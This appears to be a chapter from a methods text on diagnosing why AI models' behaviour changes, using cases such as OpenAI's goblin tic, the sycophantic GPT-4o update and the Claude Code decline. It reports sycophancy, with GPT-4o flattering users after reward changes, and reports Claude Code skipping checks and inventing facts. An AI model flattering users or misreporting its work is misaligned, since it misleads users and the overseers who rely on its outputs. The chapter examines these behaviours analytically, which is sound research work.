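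If training raises the score of a rare token by $\delta$ in every context, the softmax function multiplies its probability by about $e^{\delta}$ in every context. With $\delta = 1$, a rate of 0.1% under the Nerdy prompt becomes 0.27%, and a rate of 0.001% elsewhere becomes 0.0027%. We would therefore expect equal proportional growth if the model had acquired a general tendency to use the word. But we would see the same growth if the tendency came from some other reward or set of examples in the same training run. The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit had become general, but the evidence for its source comes from the reward audit.

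OpenAI also suspected a feedback loop. Replies with creature words earned high rewards, some of those replies became training examples, and the next round of training made the words more common. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search would be stronger evidence if the count were compared with one from the data of a model that predates the habit, because some texts have good reason to mention a goblin.

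Later events separated the effects of the prompt and the training, largely by accident. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement, which suggests the prompt was a cause. But GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it, so the Nerdy prompt can't explain that increase. Inherited examples are the likely explanation, because GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

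OpenAI then suppressed the habit in Codex with an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes its opening as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons." OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can run the same tasks with and without it and measure how much it suppresses the habit. The command deletes every line of the prompt that contains "goblins," including any other text on those lines.

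OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would test the least supported step in its account, that the reward made creature words spread beyond the Nerdy personality. If OpenAI repeated GPT-5.4's reinforcement learning without that reward, creature words staying rare outside the Nerdy personality would show that the reward caused the spread, while a rise would point to something else in the training. A second run could measure the feedback loop by keeping the reward but excluding the model's own replies from later training examples. For future models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so a drop in goblin mentions won't show which change did more. OpenAI's account is still probably right, because no other explanation fits the reward audit, the parallel rise and GPT-5.5 as well. That may be enough certainty for a developer when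 the habit is harmless and easy to fix.

### Two accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI was less successful in tracing why its April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to a single mistake, giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, published on May 2, says that several changes may have together contributed, and gives the new reward based on users' ratings as one example. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. OpenAI had seen users' saved memories make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

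An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals gives the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average:

| Weights in the total reward | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
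| Main reward 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main reward 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favors honesty with either new signal alone, but it favors flattery with both, because the main reward's weight has then fallen below two-thirds. OpenAI suspected this kind of mechanism but published no measurements of how far its main reward had weakened.

The offline tests and the live trial had both looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. The trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had trained the model to earn. A more flattering model could therefore do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI released the update based on the trial results and later called that the wrong decision.

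OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version can help test whether an update caused a problem. But the new prompt came less than a day before the old weights, so comparing Saturday's replies with Wednesday's would mix the effects of both changes. OpenAI could separate these effects by running both sets of weights with both prompts.

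A rollback also reverses every change in the update, so it can't show which one mattered. If OpenAI kept the models from its separate tests of the adjustments, it could have scored each on a new test of sycophancy to see what each change did alone, without retraining. Testing OpenAI's explanation, that the update weakened the influence of the main reward, would still require new training runs. These could either leave out one change at a time or keep all the changes and restore the main reward to its old influence. If the second kind of run removed the flattery, that would be good evidence for OpenAI's explanation.

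### What published checkpoints allow

Outsiders can do some of this work on open models whose developers publish more than the finished weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, releases intermediate checkpoints and training data for its OLMo models. The OLMo 3 study of test recognition found that the link between mentioning a test and refusing grew during the last stage of training, but could not explain why. A researcher could start from the checkpoint before that stage, rerun the stage without particular tasks, and see whether the link still grew, for a small fraction of the cost of training the whole model.

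Experiments on the early stages are mostly beyond outsiders' means, but developers sometimes publish their own. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that varied when images joined the training data. The total amount of image data stayed the same, so a later start meant a denser mix:

| Images join | Share of images from then on | Visual reasoning | Text knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
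| At the start | 10% | 43.8 | 45.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway through | 20% | 40.7 | 43.9 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 39.0 | 43.1 | 24.0 |

The early start did best on all three measures, but it's unclear whether this was due to the timing or the lower proportion of image data in the mix, because the two always changed together. Separating them would require varying the total amount of image data, which would add another confound. The experiment measured abilities, not tendencies such as refusal, but the same design would work for safety examples. A developer could train one model with safety examples mixed in from the start and another with them added at the end, then compare the finished models' refusals.

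An experiment on an open model can show that a training stage is able to produce a behavior, but not that it did so in a particular commercial model, since that model's data, size and order of stages may all be different.

### Tracing a behavior to training examples

Even when a stage is known to be responsible, it may contain millions of examples. The simplest way to narrow them down is to search the text for the behavior, as OpenAI did for goblins. This fails when the examples don't resemble the behavior. Training on Kaplan's dataset of harmful medical advice made models more self-interested, but searching that data for attempts to gain money or influence would have missed the examples responsible.

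*Training-data attribution* estimates instead how much each example pushed the behavior up or down. Training on an example $z$ moves the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction that most reduces the model's error $L$ on it, so $\theta$ changes by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $B$ is a smooth measure of the behavior, such as the log probability that the model opens with a refusal, then the step changes it by approximately

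$$\Delta B \approx -\eta \, \nabla B(\theta) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

The dot product compares the direction that would increase refusals with the direction in which the example pushed the weights. An example that pushed toward refusing gets a positive score, whatever its subject. Adding up the scores from every step that used the example estimates its total influence, and researchers can approximate this sum from saved checkpoints without repeating the whole training.

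The estimate leaves out how each training step changes the effect of later ones, which matters when further stages follow. It can also mislead when many examples teach the same lesson. If 10,000 examples all encourage caution, removing the highest-scoring one will change almost nothing, because the other 9,999 remain. High scores therefore only indicate which examples may have caused the change. To test whether they did, the developer removes the top-scoring group, trains again, and compares the result with a model trained without a random group of the same size. Outsiders need the training data and the weights to do this, so they can't do it for most commercial models.

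### Comparing the internals of two models

An evaluator who has both versions' weights but no training records can still look for what changed inside the model by comparing the two versions on the same prompts. In the medical example from Ciaperoni and colleagues, an analysis of the new version alone might find that it relies heavily on words such as "mild" and "wait," but the old version may have done the same. Only a comparison can show that the new version relies more on those words than the old one did, and less on "chest pain."

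One common comparison runs both versions on the same inputs and measures how similar their internal activity is at each layer. If the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$ hold the two versions' activity for each input, with the averages subtracted, a standard measure called *centered kernel alignment* is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X_A^{\top} X_B \rVert^2}{\lVert X_A^{\top} X_A \rVert \, \lVert X_B^{\top} X_B \rVert}$$

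where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the layers arrange the inputs in the same way, even if one is a rotated copy of the other. A low value shows where the models diverge, but the divergence may have nothing to do with refusals. A new version that has learned a great deal of chemistry will differ in many layers whether or not it has become more cautious.

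Other methods break the activity of both models into features that a person can often interpret, such as mentions of poison or signs of a suspicious request, and list the ones that changed. A feature on that list is a better candidate for the cause than a whole layer. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that its change may not be specific to the intervention, because any further training changes some features. Running the same analysis on a placebo model would show which features change even without the intervention.

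*Activation patching* tests whether an internal difference affects behavior. The evaluator runs version B on a request, replaces part of its internal activity with what version A produced at the same point, and checks whether B still refuses. Suppose B normally refuses 90 of the 500 requests, but only 66 when one small component has A's activity. Restoring that component's old activity then removes 24 of the 30 additional refusals. The component has to be small because replacing all the activity at a given layer amounts to running A up to that layer and B from there on, which shows only that the difference arose somewhere before that layer. The two versions must also be closely related, because activity from an unrelated model would be meaningless in B.

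Patching can show how the weights produce the extra refusals, but not which part of training caused them to do so. Safety training, a coding stage and reused replies from an older model could each produce the same component. To connect it to a stage, the evaluator needs the intermediate checkpoints again. If the patch makes no difference in the checkpoint just before safety training but removes most of the extra refusals in the one just after, safety training is a likely cause. The evidence is stronger if a placebo stage of the same length doesn't produce the component.

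## How wrong explanations take hold in public

Most people who explain a change in a model's behavior rely on their own experience, other people's complaints and perhaps some log files, with no checkpoints or training records. They often settle on a cause before anyone has tested it. The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 are an unusually useful case because a user published detailed measurements at the time and Anthropic later published the dates of its changes.

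### The audit of Claude Code

Users were already complaining in early March. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) says that on April 2, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD filed a report on GitHub in which she called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" since its February updates. The report drew more than 2,200 reactions in a few days. It was based on an audit of 6,852 session files, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote up. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's history of the episode, credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik.

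According to the audit, the model had stopped checking before it acted. It read 6.6 files per edit until February 12, but only 2.0 after March 8. Between those periods, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

The audit pointed to a change in the log files as the cause. Between March 5 and March 12, Claude Code gradually stopped saving the text of the model's thinking, and the audit found that this "redaction" matched the decline "precisely." Many readers concluded that Anthropic had secretly cut the model's thinking and then hidden the evidence.

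The audit's own figures don't fit redaction as the cause. Each block of thinking carries a signature, and while the text was still visible, longer thinking came with a longer signature. The audit could therefore estimate how much the model thought even after the text disappeared. The median was about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once redaction was complete. Thinking had shrunk by two-thirds before redaction began, and hardly changed while it spread. The ratio of reads to edits had also fallen mostly in February:

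| Week starting | Files read per edit | Known changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 (three days) | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Model begins deciding how long to think |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; redaction begins |
| March 9 | 2.2 | Redaction complete |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug starts to discard earlier thinking |
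| March 30 | 1.6 | |

The work changed over the same weeks. In February, the developer ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler. In early March, it was five to more than ten sessions across ten projects. A new project needs more new files and has less existing code to read, so the ratio could fall even if the model had not changed. Tracking one project through both months would have removed some of this confound.

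The baseline also had little data. The audit's percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and 14,900 in the bad one. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, and February's look incomplete too, with 1,498 API requests for 5,608 prompts, although every prompt should need at least one. The audit reports that requests rose 80-fold from February to March, but with one request per prompt in February, the rise would have been only 21-fold.

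A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer wrote the script in response to such incidents, so it apparently wasn't running in the good period. Searching saved transcripts from both periods for the same phrases would have been a fairer comparison.

The other finding was that the median signature length varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day after redaction, compared with 2.6-fold before. The audit presented this as a sign that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy. However, the two hours with the longest signatures contained only 13 and 50 of nearly 10,800 thinking blocks, and without those hours the variation is 2.6-fold, the same as before redaction.

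*Thinking Depth Regression* repeats the 8.8 figure. It also reports that the estimated monthly cost rose from $345 to $42,121 because bad output needed endless correction. The audit attributes part of that increase to the developer's decision to run more sessions, but the second article omits this.

Using Claude to interpret the logs added another problem. A model has no information about its effort setting or the server it runs on unless software puts it in the input, so the write-up's explanation that the model lacked the thinking "budget" to check its work may not be the inside knowledge it sounds like. The audit also counted the model's admissions that its work was "lazy and wrong" as evidence of a decline. But the model made them after the user had complained, and a model that tends to agree with its user might make them regardless of what caused the mistake.

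### Anthropic's changing explanation

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied on GitHub and reposted his answer on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said that redaction only hid the thinking and did not reduce it, and that two other changes had probably affected how long the model thought. On February 9, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think on each turn. On March 3, the default effort for Opus 4.6 had fallen to medium (Anthropic later gave the date as March 4). Users who wanted more thinking could raise the setting. Cherny then closed the issue.

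This was a better explanation than redaction, but a change made in March can't explain shorter thinking in late February. Only adaptive thinking fits that part of the decline. The explanation had another problem, which Cherny found when he read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. He later reported that the model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off.

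Five transcripts are weak evidence for that too. The model may skip thinking on questions that look like simple recall, and it may also be most likely to invent something on those questions. Rerunning the same turns several times with adaptive thinking on and off would have tested the idea. Two users switched adaptive thinking off, and one reported a huge improvement while the other soon had similarly poor results.

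The second reply appeared on Hacker News about five hours after the first, while the GitHub issue stayed closed. Someone who followed only GitHub would have thought Anthropic still blamed users' settings.

### What the postmortem settled

On April 23, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Active in 2026 | Models | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Seemed less intelligent |
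| Bug repeatedly discarded earlier thinking once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus models |

Users were right that Claude Code had become worse, and those who suspected it was thinking less were partly right about the cause. No good evidence supports the claims that redaction caused the decline or that Anthropic had secretly weakened the weights. Willison concluded that the faults lay in the harness, not the models.

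Cherny's first reply was also partly right, since lower default effort turned out to be one of the causes. But the bug had been active for at least a week by then, and raising the effort setting would not have stopped it from discarding earlier thinking. Anthropic also assured users that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the weights, but Claude Code customers also get the default effort setting, which the company had deliberately lowered after its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort.

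The overlapping changes made users' reports hard to reconcile. In early April, someone who returned to a session after a long lunch had both medium effort and the bug, while a colleague who never paused had only medium effort. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because an unrelated internal experiment interfered and a change to how the program displays thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Many employees were also using a different build from the public.

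A fourth change affected how quickly people reached their usage limits. *Thinking Depth Regression* reports that Sean Swanson examined 119,866 API calls and found that from March 6, Claude Code saved most prompts for reuse for only five minutes instead of an hour. When a saved prompt expires, the next request has to process the text again, which can use up a subscriber's allowance faster. Anthropic believes the complaints about limits came from the bug, which would also have used up allowances faster but started 20 days later. Both may have contributed.

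The postmortem does not explain the decline in February, because the earliest of the three changes it identifies came in March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms in the audit "align closely" with those changes, but the dates mostly do not match, and the last change came two weeks after Laurenzo filed her report. The February decline may have come from adaptive thinking, which the postmortem does not mention, from the arrival of Opus 4.6 that month, or from the developer's changing work.

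Some of the evidence in the press was no better than the audit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign that the problems had significantly affected code quality. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. A gap of one or two points between different models is almost no evidence of what happened to Claude Code in March. In the same article, the head of another security company reports a 47% drop in code quality without explaining how his team combined defects, security issues and unfinished tasks into one figure. That April, BridgeMind claimed that Opus 4.6 had become much worse at avoiding fabrication, but based this on two different sets of tasks. Because Claude Code had declined, weak evidence seemed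 to confirm what people already knew.

### What outsiders can check in a company's account

Anthropic wrote the postmortem about its own product while customers were canceling subscriptions, so it had an interest in naming causes that sounded accidental and were already fixed. Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power, and the company acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic discarded old thinking to save money on idle sessions and used reducing delays as an excuse. Tests can't determine the company's motive, and the bug would have caused the same damage regardless of motive.

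Much of the mechanism can be checked, though, because all three changes were in what Claude Code sends to the API: an effort value, a header that makes the API clear old thinking, and the system prompt. Anyone who can still install an old release could intercept its requests, as Huang did, and look for all three. Anthropic publishes a changelog for Claude Code, and according to its postmortem, version 2.1.101 fixed the bug and everything was resolved by version 2.1.116. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. A recording of the requests would confirm or refute that claim.

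InfoQ also reports that the same user wrote a script to counteract the instructions, and it treats the improvement as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. The script countered five habits at once, so it might have improved the output even if the length limits had been harmless. Nobody compared the results with sessions that didn't use the script.

The 3% drop is harder to check because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its size. Both Opus models remained available through the API after the incident, so outsiders could put the line back into a prompt and run their own tasks. If the drop was 3 percentage points, then by Liu and Han's figures a reliable test would need about 1,200 tasks, each run once with the line and once without it. Nobody could have noticed a difference that small during the four days the line was active, although it may have been larger on some kinds of work.

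Users could also test Anthropic's statement that the change did not affect its API, but only if they had already been running the same tasks through it. They had some reason not to accept such a statement without checking, because the 2025 serving bugs had affected the API.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in July

Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first complained that it used up their allowances too quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that OpenAI responded by changing the default settings and the model picker so that fewer people would end up on unnecessarily expensive levels. Some multi-agent workflows had also become worse at launch. After the change, anyone who accepted a cheaper default could get less thinking from a model with the same name.

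In mid-July, OpenAI also reduced Codex's *context window*, the amount of text the model can work with at once, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained on X that the larger window had caused subscribers to be charged for more usage than intended. According to dsebastien's *OpenAI shrank the Codex context window on purpose*, OpenAI did not announce the change, which surfaced in Codex's public code. Some users would therefore have learned of it only when the harness began to summarize long sessions earlier and the model lost track of details.

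According to another report that month, a hidden effort value for GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen from 960 to 128. An 87% drop in that value may not mean an 87% cut in thinking. If the value was an upper limit, for example, and most replies stayed below 128, the change would affect only the few that needed more. Measuring the effect on users would require token counts and success rates at both values.

People who said the model had been "nerfed" suggested that OpenAI had weakened the weights, which a lower effort value doesn't do. But saying "there was no nerf" is also misleading if only the weights were unchanged and subscribers were getting less thinking or a smaller context window for the same price. The two sides could agree on the facts and still contradict each other, because they used "nerf" to refer to different parts of the system. If OpenAI was trying the lower value on only some accounts,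 two subscribers could also have had different experiences on the same day, with nothing on their screens to show why.

A test could easily have distinguished effort from context as the cause. A short, new session never fills even the smaller context window, so if short tasks also went worse, effort would be a likelier cause. If problems appeared only in sessions longer than about 258,000 tokens, where the smaller window took effect, the window would be the better explanation. Neither result would rule out changes elsewhere. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimizations at every major layer of OpenAI's system, including the models and the software that runs them.

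### Two sets of complaints without a known cause

Complaints about GPT-6 Astra began in September 2026, within days of its release. 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article uploaded by a contributor to the Chinese news site, reports that Chinese-language users were affected most and that many believed OpenAI was sending them to weaker models. The evidence was mostly forum posts. Some people said that an app update on September 15 had helped a little, but a run of bad answers that occurs by chance also tends to end without a fix.

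The article suggests several tests, such as asking the model for its knowledge date or having it draw a cormorant on a bicycle. Asking for the knowledge date is a weak check because the answer can stay the same while the model's behavior changes, as Vasilyev found with Claude Opus 5. A single drawing is also weak evidence because the same model may draw well on one attempt and badly on the next.

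A web page offered a more promising method. It posed three challenges and guessed which model was answering from the supposedly random numbers it gave. This resembles the audit by Miao and colleagues, which asked far more questions and could still mistake a change of configuration for a different model. A better test of the routing claim would send many such questions on the same day from accounts inside and outside the affected group. All the questions would be in the same language, because Astra might have been weaker in Chinese from the first day, which would explain a difference between languages without any rerouting.

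Two months later, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported a poll asking Android Authority readers whether they felt Gemini had gotten worse in recent months. Of more than 1,200 voters, over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no, and 14.6% were unsure. Among those who use Gemini, almost 65% said yes.

People with a complaint are more likely to vote in a poll like this. Suppose that only 20% of readers who use Gemini thought it had gotten worse, but that they were 7.4 times as likely to vote as everyone else. The poll would still show 65%, because

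$$\frac{0.2 \times 7.4}{0.2 \times 7.4 + 0.8} \approx 0.65$$

Collecting ten times as many votes the same way would not fix this. The question also mentioned only a decline. "Gemini" covers several models, subscription tiers and products, so the voters were not all judging the same thing.

One reader saw that Gemini's responses had become less comprehensive and wrote that they were "clearly configured to use less compute." A new system prompt or different post-training could have shortened them without any change in available computing power. Another reader, who used Claude Code every day, found Gemini poor by comparison, but a product can seem worse because its competitors have improved.

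### How an unchanged model can seem to decline

OpenAI's Peter Welinder gave a similar explanation in 2023, when users said that GPT-4 was getting worse. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Vice President Denies They’re Making ChatGPT Stupider* quotes him as saying that with heavier use, "you start noticing issues you didn't see before."

The arithmetic partly supports him. If a model fails on 2% of tasks, someone who gives it 20 tasks a month will see a failure about every ten weeks, while someone who gives it 500 will see ten a month. The developer in the Claude Code audit had gone from running a few sessions at a time to more than ten, so the number of failures that needed attention would have risen even if the failure rate had not.

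People also give a model harder work once they trust it. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If 80% of a user's tasks are easy, it will solve 82% of all the user's tasks. If the share of easy tasks falls to 40%, the success rate falls to 66%, a drop of 16 points with no change in the model.

But the complaints about GPT-4 coincided with real changes between its March and June snapshots, and Welinder's explanation doesn't show that novelty was the cause. Accepting that explanation too readily can lead users to blame themselves wrongly. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users assumed they were at fault during the seven weeks before the postmortem. One developer, in a post on X that Nolan quotes, said people had made users question the quality of their work. LeadDev argues that Anthropic's silence also encouraged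 speculation. A short notice in March, posted where users would read it and giving the old and new effort values, would have ruled out some of that speculation.

### Comparisons that would have tested these claims

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of a product change with the effects of everything else that happened in the same weeks. A comparison group that went through those weeks without the suspected change can remove much of the influence of those other events. For Claude Code, the API could have served as that group.

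Suppose a developer had saved 500 coding tasks and run them in February and again in late March, once in Claude Code and once in a fixed harness that called the same model through the API:

| Setup | Solved in February | Solved in late March | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Fixed harness through the API | 66% | 64% | −2 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives a *difference in differences*:

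$$(61 - 70) - (64 - 66) = -7 \text{ points}$$

The 7 points are an estimate of the effect of whatever changed only in Claude Code. A result like this would have suggested, weeks before Anthropic's explanation, that the cause was in the program's prompt, settings or software rather than in the weights. The estimate assumes that the two setups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The developer can partly check this by testing both several times before the suspected change. The estimate is also noisier than a single comparison. By Wang's rule of thumb, each change has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 3 points.

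The dates of the three changes provide another test. None was active from April 10 to April 16, so if they caused most of the trouble, results should have improved that week and then become slightly worse. Opus 4.7 arrived on the same day as the length limits, so the comparison with later sessions should include only those that used Opus 4.6. One user might not collect enough data in a few days, but many users could have pooled their logs.

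A user could also have run an experiment without waiting for dates. Before each new task, they could have tossed a coin to set the effort to medium or high, then recorded whether the task succeeded. Each hard task would then have been equally likely to fall into either group. Comparing users who chose high effort with those who kept the default would have been less reliable, because people with difficult work are more likely to change the setting. To look for the bug, the user could have paused a random half of their sessions for more than an hour and checked whether the model forgot more in those.

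A staggered release can help separate a real change from fading novelty. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers got it over the next few days. If overloaded servers or a new setting made Astra worse, both groups should have noticed on the same date. If the novelty wore off, each group should have become less satisfied after about the same number of days of use. Because the groups started only days apart, telling these patterns apart would require daily ratings, and the first organizations were probably not typical users. OpenAI also updated the Codex harness at launch, so the comparison would have to stay within one product.

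To find out whether a change is in an app or on the provider's servers, testers can run saved prompts through an old and a new release of the app on the same day, with the same pinned model version. If only the new release does worse, the cause is probably in the app. If both do worse than the old release did originally, the cause is more likely on the servers. This test fails if the old release downloads the new settings. For example, OpenAI's servers supplied the size of Codex's context window, so installing an older release might not have restored the larger window.

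The complaint about Gemini was about the general quality of its replies, so the fairest test would be blind. Testers would send saved prompts to the same product again, mix the new replies with the old ones, and have people choose the better reply to each prompt without knowing the dates. The raters' attachment to an earlier version could not directly influence the result, although they might still recognize a style. The test would need old replies saved before the complaints began, along with a record of the product, model and settings that produced them.
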